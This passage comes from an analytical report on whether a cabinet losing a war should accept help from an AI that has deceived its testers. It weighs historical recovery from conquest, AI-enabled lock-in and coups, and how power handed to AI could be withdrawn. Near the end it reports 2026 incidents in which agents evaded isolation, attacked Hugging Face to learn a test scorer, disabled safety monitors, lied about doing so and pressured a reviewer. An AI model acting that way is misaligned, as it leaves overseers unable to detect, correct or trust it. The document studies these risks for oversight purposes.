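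So the 2 percent in the worked example is a fair guess for people living under a dictatorship of their own, which is the right comparison for a faction that loses a domestic power struggle. The figure is a less direct guide for an occupied country, because Geddes and colleagues code years of foreign occupation separately. The neighbour's own stability may matter more there. In 11 of the 13 recoveries on Christopher's list, the conqueror had lost a world war or was collapsing. The cabinet might therefore ask how often governments like the neighbour's collapse, and whether a collapse would make the neighbour give up its conquests.

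How a dictatorship ends also seems to affect what follows it. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invasions gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other differences between these countries. Even so, anyone planning to submit now and revolt later should allow for a real chance that the rebels become the next dictators.

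### The Baltic states and the end of communist rule in Europe

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent for a little over twenty years when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. Soviet officials staged elections with a single candidate for each seat, and the resulting parliaments asked to join the Union. Germany occupied the three countries from 1941, and the Soviet army returned in 1944. Partisans fought on in the forests into the 1950s and lost. Soviet authorities deported well over 100,000 people, and people from elsewhere in the Union settled in the region. Ethnic Latvians fell from about three quarters of Latvia's population before the war to about half in 1989.

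The three Baltic states became independent again in 1991, after 51 years. At a recovery rate of 2 percent a year, a conquered people has a 64 percent chance of recovering within that time, so the wait was not unusually long or short. But a constant rate fits this history poorly, because the chance was probably close to zero in most of those years and rose steeply after about 1988. An observer in 1980 could reasonably have concluded from forty years of failure that Soviet rule would last.

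Their legal status also helped the Baltic states regain independence. They were full republics of the Soviet Union, with their own borders and parliaments, and the full republics became sovereign when the Union dissolved. Tannu Tuva, a small country on the Mongolian border that the Soviet Union absorbed in 1944, was only an autonomous republic, which was a lower rank. As Christopher notes, it did not get the option of independence in 1991, and it remains part of Russia.

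The communist governments of eastern Europe fell within a few months of one another in 1989. Soviet troops had saved communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. Once the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that the troops would not intervene again, governments that depended on them had little else to rely on.

People who had expected communist rule to end, as Russell did in 1954, can claim a good deal of support from these events. They were right about Europe, where it ended within a normal lifetime. But the dozens of changes of flag between 1989 and 1991 are not independent confirmations, since most of them followed from what happened in Moscow.

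The record outside Europe is also much less favourable. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988. Five soon ceased to exist, Afghanistan fell to warlords, five became democracies, and the old regime survived in the other five. Communist parties still govern China, Vietnam and North Korea. China alone has far more people than the entire Soviet bloc had, so most people living under communist rule in 1988 did not see it end.

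The end of communist rule did not always bring self-government. Among the successor states and the older countries that survived, 61 percent became democracies after the old regime collapsed. New autocratic regimes took power in Belarus, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan.

The communist parties of China and Vietnam won power in their own revolutions and wars and still hold it, while most of those in eastern Europe owed their position to the Soviet army and have since lost it. This suggests that people throw off foreign rule more easily than a dictatorship with roots in their own country. There are exceptions, as the Soviet regime was home-grown and fell, while North Korea's began under Soviet occupation and has survived. If the pattern is real, a country that loses to its neighbour is more likely to recover than a faction that loses to its fellow citizens.

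### Why human rulers lose their grip

An occupier needs clerks to collect taxes, engineers to run the railways, police officers who know the streets, and loyal soldiers. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the city to reverse the country's reforms, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Rulers also die or lose the support of the people around them. Geddes and colleagues report that dictators last about seven years on average before being ousted, half as long as the average regime. Either event gives the opposition an opportunity, though not a very reliable one. About half of dictatorships outlive the dictator, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes lead to democracy. Monarchies may last longest partly because they settle the succession in advance.

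An occupier's foreign rivals can defeat it or arm its subjects, but they do so for their own reasons and may not leave the liberated country free. The Soviet and American troops who ended Japanese rule in Korea in 1945 divided the country between them, and the people in the northern half still do not govern themselves.

Holding down a hostile population also strains the occupying power. By the early 1970s Portugal had spent more than a decade fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. In 1974 army officers who were tired of these wars overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, which had needed the army's loyalty to stay in power, and by the end of 1975 all three colonies were independent.

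*Rethinking the End of Empire* lists similar causes from comparative studies of how empires gave way to new states: nationalist movements, a territory's existing legal autonomy, the preferences of powerful states, and the weakening of empires by war or global economic downturns. The studies also point to a change in ideas about legitimacy, from the rights of dynasties to the rights of peoples. That change is fairly recent. In *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon describe a long period of consolidation, by the end of which only a third of the states that had existed a century earlier remained. The collapse of empires then produced many smaller states during the twentieth century.

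Secessionist movements also became significantly more common after 1945, as Fazal and Griffiths (2014) found in *Membership Has Its Privileges*. They argue that security, economic and normative changes had raised the benefits of having a state. Much of the evidence for recovery therefore comes from an era that was unusually good for small nations. If that era is ending, a recovery rate based on it is too high.

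### Defeats that nobody reversed

Rome captured Carthage in 146 BC, destroyed the city and enslaved the survivors. The Carthaginian language was still spoken in North Africa for centuries, but the state never came back, and the city later built on the site was Roman. In the 1750s the Qing empire conquered the Dzungars, a Mongol people who had ruled much of Central Asia. Most of the Dzungars were massacred, fled or died of smallpox, and the Qing then settled other peoples on the land. On the larger Caribbean islands, forced labour, violence and disease killed most of the Taíno within a few generations of Columbus's arrival. The Taíno have descendants today but no state.

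Many Native nations in North America still exist and govern some of their land. They have little prospect of recovering the rest, because the settlers' descendants outnumber them many times over and, unlike an occupying army that might go home, regard the country as their own.

Losing factions have fared very differently. After the Finnish civil war of 1918, the winning side executed thousands of Reds and let thousands more die in prison camps, yet Social Democrats were leading a government by the end of 1926. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and allied militias killed at least several hundred thousand members and suspected supporters of the Communist Party, then one of the largest in the world. The resulting dictatorship fell in 1998 and Indonesia became a democracy, but the party never recovered and is still illegal.

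Cases like these are easy to miss because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. Human Bridges' *Dead States, Living Borders* (2025) discusses the revival of Armenia, Vietnam and Poland. Nobody could estimate a recovery rate from these countries alone, because all of them recovered. A fair sample would also have to include states like Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863). Both examples come from Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, which adds that many other states, including Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, died and later returned, usually as colonial rule ended.

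Official lists of states can build in the same bias. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, included a state before 1920 only if both Britain and France had set up diplomatic missions there. In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal describes adding states that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with either country. Her longer list still leaves out peoples who had no such treaty with either country, many of whom were the easiest to destroy. In *How States Die*, Lemke uses a broader idea of statehood and finds far more state deaths.

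Other omissions lower the estimated recovery rate. Christopher leaves out countries such as Luxembourg, which disappeared only for the duration of a world war. The strict version of a dataset by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, counts a state as dead only after more than 25 years without sovereignty, so it would exclude Ethiopia's recovery after six years under Italian rule.

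Even an accurate recovery rate would not count the people who died before the recovery. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795. It returned after the First World War "in a very different body", as Lukowski puts it. Nobody who remembered the old state was alive to see the new one, which Germany destroyed in 1939. Biskupska writes in *Survivors* that by the end of 1944 Warsaw was a mountain of rubble, and the people who had built independent Poland and lived in the city were dead, in prison or in exile. Poland is independent today, and wartime Poland would have counted as a quick recovery in Christopher's data if he had included it. But the Germans and their helpers murdered about nine in ten of the country's Jews.

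### What the victor wants

The victor's intentions for the defeated are the most useful thing to know when choosing past cases for comparison. A conqueror who wants to tax people needs them alive and working, but one who wants only their land may prefer to kill or expel them.

| The victor's aim | Comparable cases | Prospects for the defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute | The Russian principalities under the Mongols | Local rulers usually stay in place, and payments stop when the victor weakens |
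| Rule | Korea under Japan; the Baltic states in the Soviet Union | Independence often returns, sometimes after decades |
| Assimilation | Hejaz, which became part of Saudi Arabia | Recovery becomes less likely as people adopt the victor's identity or settlers outnumber them |
| Extermination | The Dzungars; the Jews of Poland | No recovery for the dead; survivors may be too few or too scattered to restore anything |

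Christopher's figures support the view that the victor's aims matter. Six of the eight states lost to colonial expansion were later restored, as were seven of the nine annexed on ideological grounds, but only two of the nine lost through national unification. This contrast overstates the difference in their prospects of recovery, because some of the unified peoples, such as the East Germans, had little wish to separate again. But a victor who persuades the next generation that it belongs to the victor's nation has also removed the wish to undo the defeat. It is hard to say whether that is a recovery, a permanent loss or neither, and counting restored states cannot settle it.

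The 1.4 percent rate from conquered states applies only if the neighbour wants to rule the country. In the third year of a war, the neighbour probably holds some of the country's territory, and its conduct there is better evidence of its aims than its speeches. The cabinet can find out whether the neighbour is collecting taxes there, replacing the schoolteachers, bringing in settlers or digging mass graves. A victor's aims can also get worse, especially if resistance makes the population more trouble to rule than it is worth.

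### Why the rate is not constant

The yearly chance of recovery changes over time and depends on events elsewhere, though the formula assumes otherwise. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2016, found that the frequency of breakdowns has risen and fallen in cycles. A defeated people may therefore wait decades and then get its chance at the same time as others. The chance may also fall gradually as settlers arrive and the old institutions fade from memory, or rise as the founding generation of rulers dies and its ideology loses its appeal.

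Uncertainty about the rate itself causes a larger error. Suppose the cabinet thinks the recovery rate would be either 4 percent a year or zero, with equal probability. Using the average, 2 percent, gives the same 80 percent chance of recovery within 80 years as before. The true chance is about 48 percent, because the defeated side would never recover if the rate were zero. If the first 40 years passed without recovery, the probability that the rate was zero would rise from 50 percent to about 84 percent.

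The cabinet should therefore estimate separately how likely the neighbour's rule is to be permanent. Past conquests are weak evidence about that, because the conquerors all needed human soldiers and officials, and the neighbour may not need them.

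## Checking whether AI would make a rival's victory permanent

If AI replaced most of the neighbour's soldiers and officials, few people would be left who could desert, go on strike or change sides. The 1.4 percent yearly recovery rate from past conquests could then be far too high. The first premise of the argument for refusing the AI's help is that defeat by a human rival is usually recoverable, and in this case that could be false.

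The economist Bryan Caplan raised a similar possibility in 2005, in extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" that he posted on Econlib. He noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in less than thirteen years. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world had been lucky. If it was luck, later rulers could learn from these failures and stay in power indefinitely.

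In a 2008 post on Econlib, he gave a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admitted this was guesswork. The cabinet's question is narrower, since the neighbour could hold one country permanently without ruling the world. But the neighbour would then have to keep every other power from freeing that country.

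### How AI could remove the causes of decay

War, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. AI could make each of these less likely.

Resistance often works because rulers need other people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators today need military personnel and civil servants. In August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, but robots that obeyed only the plotters would have done it. Machines would probably replace people gradually, though. The people who repair the drones and run the power stations could still refuse to work, so the ruler would remain vulnerable until machines did those jobs too.

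Automation may also reduce a conqueror's need for its subjects' labour. If machines do most of the work, an occupied people could lose both its bargaining power and its main protection against expulsion or murder.

AI could also find opposition early. Human secret police can listen to only a small share of conversations, while AI systems could go through nearly all of them. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, an extract on his blog Bet On It, Caplan suggests that a regime might use a cruder method, genetic testing, instead of searching for sceptical thoughts, because political orientation is partly heritable. But finding opponents is not enough to stop them. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people in 1989, and the government still fell once Soviet troops would no longer rescue it and its own forces did not fire on the crowds.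 Surveillance adds most to a ruler's security when the ruler also has forces that will always act on what it finds.

Caplan thought the most dangerous technologies were those that would help totalitarian regimes solve the problem of succession, which is finding heirs who share the ruler's aims. He argued that while free countries exist, a regime has to either expose potential heirs to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. AI systems might let a ruler avoid this choice, because they could do the research and administration themselves and keep enforcing the ruler's aims after the ruler dies.

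"AGI and Lock-in", by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of someone's values and to build institutions that pursue those values competently for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift partly because each generation reinterprets its founders, whereas digital systems could keep many identical copies of the founder's instructions and use them to correct errors. The argument is about what is technically possible, and it assumes that a ruler can first get an AI system to adopt the intended aims, since otherwise the wrong aims would become permanent.

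Outside rivals remain, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lead in AI might remove them. Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that can neutralise its opponents' defences at little cost. Finally, it forces every other country to stop its AI programme. Nobody can then catch up, so the leader has a decisive strategic advantage that it could keep.

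### Aschenbrenner's case that the free world must win

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this prospect central to his argument for racing. He argues that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing decades of military progress into a few years. To show what such a lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

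Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports this with its estimate that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence by using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

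A dictator with such power could impose his will abroad and make his rule at home permanent. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detection, and an army that never rebels because its makers programmed it to obey one man. He thinks China could win the race by stealing the key algorithms and building power stations faster than the United States. He doubts that a treaty would hold, because any country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. He concludes that an alliance of democracies has to win, preferably with a lead of about two years.

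Aschenbrenner says that he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and that people should trust in "error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". So his conclusion does not rest mainly on the claim that democratic values are better. The reason for refusing the AI's help is similar. Aschenbrenner and a minister who wants to refuse it can both care most about keeping the ability to correct mistakes, but disagree about whether a hostile government or a misaligned AI is more likely to destroy that ability.

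Aschenbrenner's argument supports the cabinet's fear of permanent defeat, but it does little to justify accepting help from an AI that has already deceived its testers. He wants a long lead so that the leader can use some of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months to check its systems. He warns that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. The cabinet has no lead and expects its capital to fall in six months.

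He also proposes that once the democracies are clearly going to win, they offer their adversaries a deal. The adversaries would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the winners would share AI's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in the adversaries' affairs. If the neighbour offered the cabinet similar terms, defeat might leave self-government largely intact. But a government with a decisive advantage could break that promise at any time, and the losers could not do anything about it.

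### Doubts about a decisive advantage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that superintelligence must meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The improvement must be sudden, because rivals can keep up with gradual progress or attack the project before it succeeds. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a rival that can still destroy several cities is not at the leader's mercy. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that both conditions are met, but neither is certain. For example, a navy that learns its submarines are becoming easier to detect has time to respond if the change takes ten years, but may have no time if it takes ten weeks.

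In a LessWrong post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz questions whether even great superiority is enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he judges that it failed in all three. This is convincing for Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the side the Americans fought now governs, but less so for Iraq, where the regime they overthrew in 2003 never came back. Aschenbrenner's example, the Gulf War, is evidence only about beating an army, not about controlling a population. The coalition of 1991 destroyed much of the Iraqi army but did not try to govern Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

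Mateusz's most striking example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where perhaps a few hundred people with Stone Age technology have violently driven off outsiders. No modern state has imposed its will on them but, as Mateusz acknowledges, nobody with the power to conquer the island has much reason to do so. His standard for success is also that a state can impose its values without unacceptable moral harm. A conqueror willing to kill the inhabitants could take the island within a day. The example is therefore reassuring only about conquerors with scruples, whom a defeated people has the least reason to fear.

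Many of the Americans' difficulties in Afghanistan also came from relying on people. Soldiers died, voters at home lost patience, and the Afghan army that was supposed to take over fell apart. An occupier using robots would avoid much of this. So although the failures of past occupations are good evidence that a technological lead alone does not produce lasting control, they are weak evidence about whether an occupier with automated police and administration could keep it.

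The neighbour might not need a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If it has nuclear weapons, it can deter other states from liberating the country while its machines suppress resistance inside. North Korea has survived for decades beside a much richer rival and with far less technology. But this kind of rule is less secure than world domination, because other states keep developing their own AI and may eventually find a way to help the conquered country. The neighbour would also face Caplan's dilemma about heirs, unless AI had already solved it.

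Mateusz adds that an AI system might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation but unable to give one country reliable control over the others. If he is right, the cabinet has the strongest case for refusing, because the neighbour's victory would be temporary and the AI's might be permanent.

### Insecure rulers and insecure democracies

Some people respond to the fear of AI-backed dictatorship by arguing that AI would endanger dictators too. The legal theorist Scott Veitch makes a version of this argument in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025). He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that neither law nor the state can hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to it as democracies. He suggests that a dictator can no more keep it out than stop the wind from carrying pollution across the border. This supports the view that dictators would be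 no safer than elected governments, but it doesn't show that they would be less safe.

A dictator who relies on AI might be easier to overthrow in some ways. A general plotting against a dictator today has to win over many officers, any of whom may betray him. If one AI system commands the whole army, a plotter needs to gain control of only that system. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden objectives that favour a particular person or group. But a dictator who trusts nobody may refuse to let independent auditors examine the system that keeps him in power, so he may never find out if its developers have made it loyal to themselves.

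An occupied people would gain little from such a coup if the new ruler inherited the same machines. Even ordinary dictatorships have rarely become democracies after a coup or other violent end. The coup would help mainly if the struggle damaged the system, or if the new ruler wanted to give up the occupied territory.

Davidson and colleagues think the same kind of coup could happen in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt one. Katzke and Futerman use this risk to object to Aschenbrenner. They argue that if superintelligence is stronger than the armed forces of every rival state, the few people who control it are also stronger than their own country's army, courts and legislature. Racing increases the risk because it means building the system quickly and in secret. AI Frontiers' *Why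 Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) makes the argument more briefly, asking how courts could enforce their rulings against an agency that had such a weapon.

The objection is strong against a project with one commander and one AI system. It is weaker where several agencies use different systems and can check one another, which is why Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from multiple independent providers. The cabinet would rely on a single AI system, so victory could lead to permanent rule by the country's own leaders.

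No automated coup has yet overthrown a government, so these arguments rest on reasoning about how one could happen. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post on routes to totalitarianism, calls the threat convincing but says there is little empirical work on it.

### A rival that cannot control its own AI

To make its victory permanent, the neighbour would need AI that could police a country, keep the ruler's aims in force after the ruler's death, and hold off foreign powers. An AI that could do all this could probably also overthrow the neighbour's government. Permanent human rule is therefore possible only if the government controls the AI. Otherwise, what looks like the neighbour's victory is an AI takeover. The prediction of permanent dominance that Amadori and colleagues describe assumes that the people who operate a superintelligence will be able to keep it under control.

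Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions for a decisive advantage make a loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. An advantage that rivals cannot match requires AI to improve extremely fast. Methods for controlling one generation of AI may not work on a much more capable one, and rapid improvement leaves little time to invent new methods. So a rival that suddenly became strong enough to rule forever would be unusually likely to have an AI it could not control.

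A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power probably makes it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves, because that person has to trust the AI and cannot easily use humans to control it. But the reader also says that if AI systems took over a country and then handed power to the person who had instructed them, this would be evidence that alignment was working. This evidence would be weaker if the AI still needed that person's cooperation, since a misaligned system would then also have a reason to behave well.

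This creates a dilemma for anyone who accepts the AI's help on the grounds that the neighbour's rule would be permanent. The more capable they think the neighbour's AI is, the more seriously they must take the possibility that it will escape the neighbour's control. The country could then end up under an AI's control whether it accepts help or refuses it. The neighbour's AI would already be running in the neighbour's data centres, and a battlefield defeat might not stop it. A neighbour that was losing the war might also give its AI more authority in the hope of recovering.

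### What this does to the estimate

The 13 recoveries behind the 1.4 percent rate give a rough idea of how much AI would have to change for a rival's victory to be permanent. Four followed the conqueror's defeat in a world war, and nine followed the retreat or break-up of an empire. If these causes are separate, the first contributes about 0.44 percentage points a year to the rate and the second about 1.0.

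| What the neighbour's AI prevents | Yearly recovery rate | Chance of recovery within 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4% | 68% |
| Defeat by outside powers | 1.0% | 55% |
| Retreat or break-up | 0.44% | 30% |
| About nine-tenths of both | 0.13% | 10% |

The causes are connected, because the Second World War also weakened the European empires that later withdrew. Still, judging by the figures, AI would have to remove nearly every route to recovery before defeat became close to permanent. Even with perfect surveillance and obedient robots, the chance of recovery within 80 years would be 30 percent if outside powers could still defeat the neighbour as often as they defeated past conquerors. If the annual chance of recovery were 0.13 percent, the chance over 80 years would fall to about 10 percent, and the occupation would have about a 27 percent chance of lasting more than a thousand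 years.

The cabinet does not know which rate applies. If it gives the 0.13 percent rate a 20 percent chance of being right and the 1.4 percent rate an 80 percent chance, the chance of recovery within 80 years is about 56 percent. If it considers the two rates equally likely, the chance of recovery is about 39 percent.

The probability of permanence needed to change the decision depends on how much the AI's help lowers the risk of defeat. In the opening hypothetical, accepting help lowered that risk by 50 percentage points and added a 10 percent risk of permanent loss. If one defeat in five would be permanent, accepting help removes as much risk of permanent loss as it adds. If more than one in five would be, a cabinet that cared only about avoiding permanent losses, and thought them all equally bad, would accept the help.

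But the cabinet should count only the permanent losses that winning the war would prevent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the neighbour's AI could make the neighbour's rule permanent, and an even chance that the neighbour would control such an AI. Defeat would then carry a 15 percent chance of permanent human rule and a 15 percent chance of takeover by the neighbour's AI. If winning the war would prevent both, the cabinet should count the full 30 percent, which favours accepting. If the neighbour's AI would take over no matter who won, it should count only 15 percent, which favours refusing.

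### Signs that defeat would be permanent

The cabinet can look for evidence about each cause of recovery.

| What to check | Suggests permanence | Suggests recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols in occupied districts | Machines that work without local officers | Conscripts and locally recruited police |
| Supply of chips, power and spare parts | The neighbour's own automated factories | Foreign companies that could stop selling |
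| Command of the neighbour's AI | One leader or one office | Several agencies with different suppliers |
| Succession | AI systems that enforce the ruler's standing orders | An ageing ruler and quarrelling heirs |
| Pace of weapons development | A sudden leap that no rival can match | Steady progress that rivals soon copy |
| Other powers' nuclear forces | Unlikely to survive a first strike | Likely to survive and retaliate |

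Patrols are probably the easiest sign to check, since the neighbour already holds some of the country's territory. If its soldiers there still take bribes, desert or refuse orders, its rule has the same weakness as that of past conquerors. The neighbour's AI programme is harder to observe, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to leave traces in energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Foreign governments can use the supply of chips as leverage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentrations of power.

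If the neighbour's drones ignore recall orders, or its AI systems hide their actions from their operators, permanent rule by the neighbour's government becomes less likely, but takeover by its AI becomes more likely. Such accidents would suggest that defeat would be worse than it had seemed, even though they show the enemy in difficulty.

Suppose the cabinet starts with a 20 percent probability that defeat would be permanent, and then learns that machines are policing a captured city without human officers. If such policing is three times as likely when the neighbour can make its rule permanent as when it cannot, the probability rises to about 43 percent. A second, similar report should change the estimate much less, because both reports may have a common cause, such as a single experimental unit that the neighbour sends from city to city.

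The neighbour has a reason to stage such displays, since an enemy who believes resistance is hopeless may surrender sooner. The AI that wants the data centre also has a reason to exaggerate them. Reports from refugees, deserters and foreign intelligence services are therefore better evidence than the AI's own analysis, as long as they reach the cabinet through channels the AI cannot tamper with.

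## Checking whether power given to a misaligned AI could be taken back

If the cabinet accepts the offer and later finds that the AI system is working against it, ministers will want to take back the power they gave. The second premise of the argument for refusing is that they may be unable to. The risk depends on what they handed over. A general can throw away a campaign plan, but a factory the system runs is harder to recover, and a data centre might let the system build its own replacement.

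Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Part of what this takes is a working control loop, in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. So the cabinet's people would have to notice the system's misconduct, ministers would have to decide to act while they still could, and the withdrawal would have to work:

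chance of taking power back = chance of noticing × chance of deciding in time × chance that withdrawal works,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 90 percent, the result is about 73 percent. If ministers are so afraid of losing the war that they have only a 40 percent chance of deciding in time, it drops to about 32 percent, and a better off switch would hardly help.

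### Five levels of power

The smallest role the cabinet could give the system is an advisory one. The system drafts plans, officers read them, and people carry out whatever the officers approve. To withdraw, the general staff goes back to writing its own plans, which is easy in the first month. After a year, the officers who knew how to plan a campaign may be dead or out of practice, or the staff may be afraid to go back because its own plans were losing the war. Bad advice can also do lasting damage before anyone distrusts it, for instance by persuading ministers to hand over more power. One warning sign is that officers almost never reject a recommendation. But they would also rarely reject good advice, so a few officers should write their own plans before seeing the system's, to check that they still can.

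Access to tools and networks is harder to withdraw. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an AI agent as a model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling the agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. The cabinet's technicians would have to close every account the system holds, including any it made for itself, and look for copies on other machines. If they miss one account, the system may use it to regain the rest. The article recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and are doing nothing, including when they work as a team. Warning signs would include access that comes back after technicians remove it and gaps in the monitoring records. A successful drill is weaker evidence if the system can tell it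 is being tested.

If the system runs logistics, the cabinet needs people who can take over deliveries of fuel, food and ammunition almost at once. Suppose 2,000 supply officers used to do this work and the cabinet has since sent 1,800 of them to the front. Recalling them would take weeks and leave gaps in the line. The system could then keep its power without resisting, because ministers would be afraid to stop it. The cabinet can measure this dependence by estimating how many days the army could keep fighting with the system off. If that number falls from thirty to three, the cabinet is losing the practical ability to switch the system off. The best test is to run one district by hand from time to time, though a hard-pressed army will be tempted to stop doing this.

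Once the system commands weapons, people must be able to recall or disable them faster than the system can use them. Manual locks, crews who can take over, and radios that the system does not run would help. Disabling the weapons would still carry a risk, because the neighbour could attack while they were off. Governments may also weaken their own ability to take back control. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A government that wants its weapons to fire even after an enemy has killed its leaders has a reason to make them hard to turn off. Signs of trouble include slow responses to recall orders, new weapons without manual controls, and approval times so short that officers can only say yes.

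The system might also design its successors. Switching it off would leave them running, so the cabinet would have to find and retire all of them and replace them with something it trusted. The system could have passed on its hidden aims to them, and engineers might be unable to tell. Hendrycks and colleagues call steering a population of rapidly evolving AI systems a "wicked problem", meaning that it is open-ended and has no purely technical solution. Engineers are losing control when they can't explain why a new version works better, or when only the old version can test the new one.

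The offer covers most of these levels. The campaign plans count as advice, the military communications count as network access, and running factories creates much the same dependence as running logistics. Merely cautious engineers worry least about the data centre, but it should be their main concern because enough computing power could let the system train a successor, whatever other limits the cabinet had set.

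### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence about whether power could be taken back comes from AI agents with access to tools and networks. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

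OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security team then closed a known weakness and, on 8 July, rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the agents' messages. That same day, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity only on 19 July. By the end of that day, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

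Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt by the agents to resist the shutdown. Hugging Face had also been defending itself, and had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into public software and invented identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, monitoring flagged it on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. No agent tried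 to break out of its test environment, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI judged the margin between failure and success to be narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

In both incidents, people took days to notice the problem and much less time to stop it. In September, an agent reached the internet from a training environment, and OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). If noticing is the weak step, an agent that interferes with monitoring is more dangerous than the immediate damage suggests.

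OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October, and Digital Journal's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) placed them in a string of safety scares. The Lithuanian report tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* describes both. One agent, told to send no messages through a workplace chat app, took this as permission to switch off alerts to the safety team. Another removed monitoring of its own activity while copying code, and later told a programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation yet and was still trying to determine whether the models were following instructions too zealously or had some tendency to avoid oversight.

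Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That is a reasonable objection to claims that the agents wanted freedom. It matters less for taking power back, because an agent that switches off an alarm through a misunderstanding leaves its operators as uninformed as one that does so deliberately.

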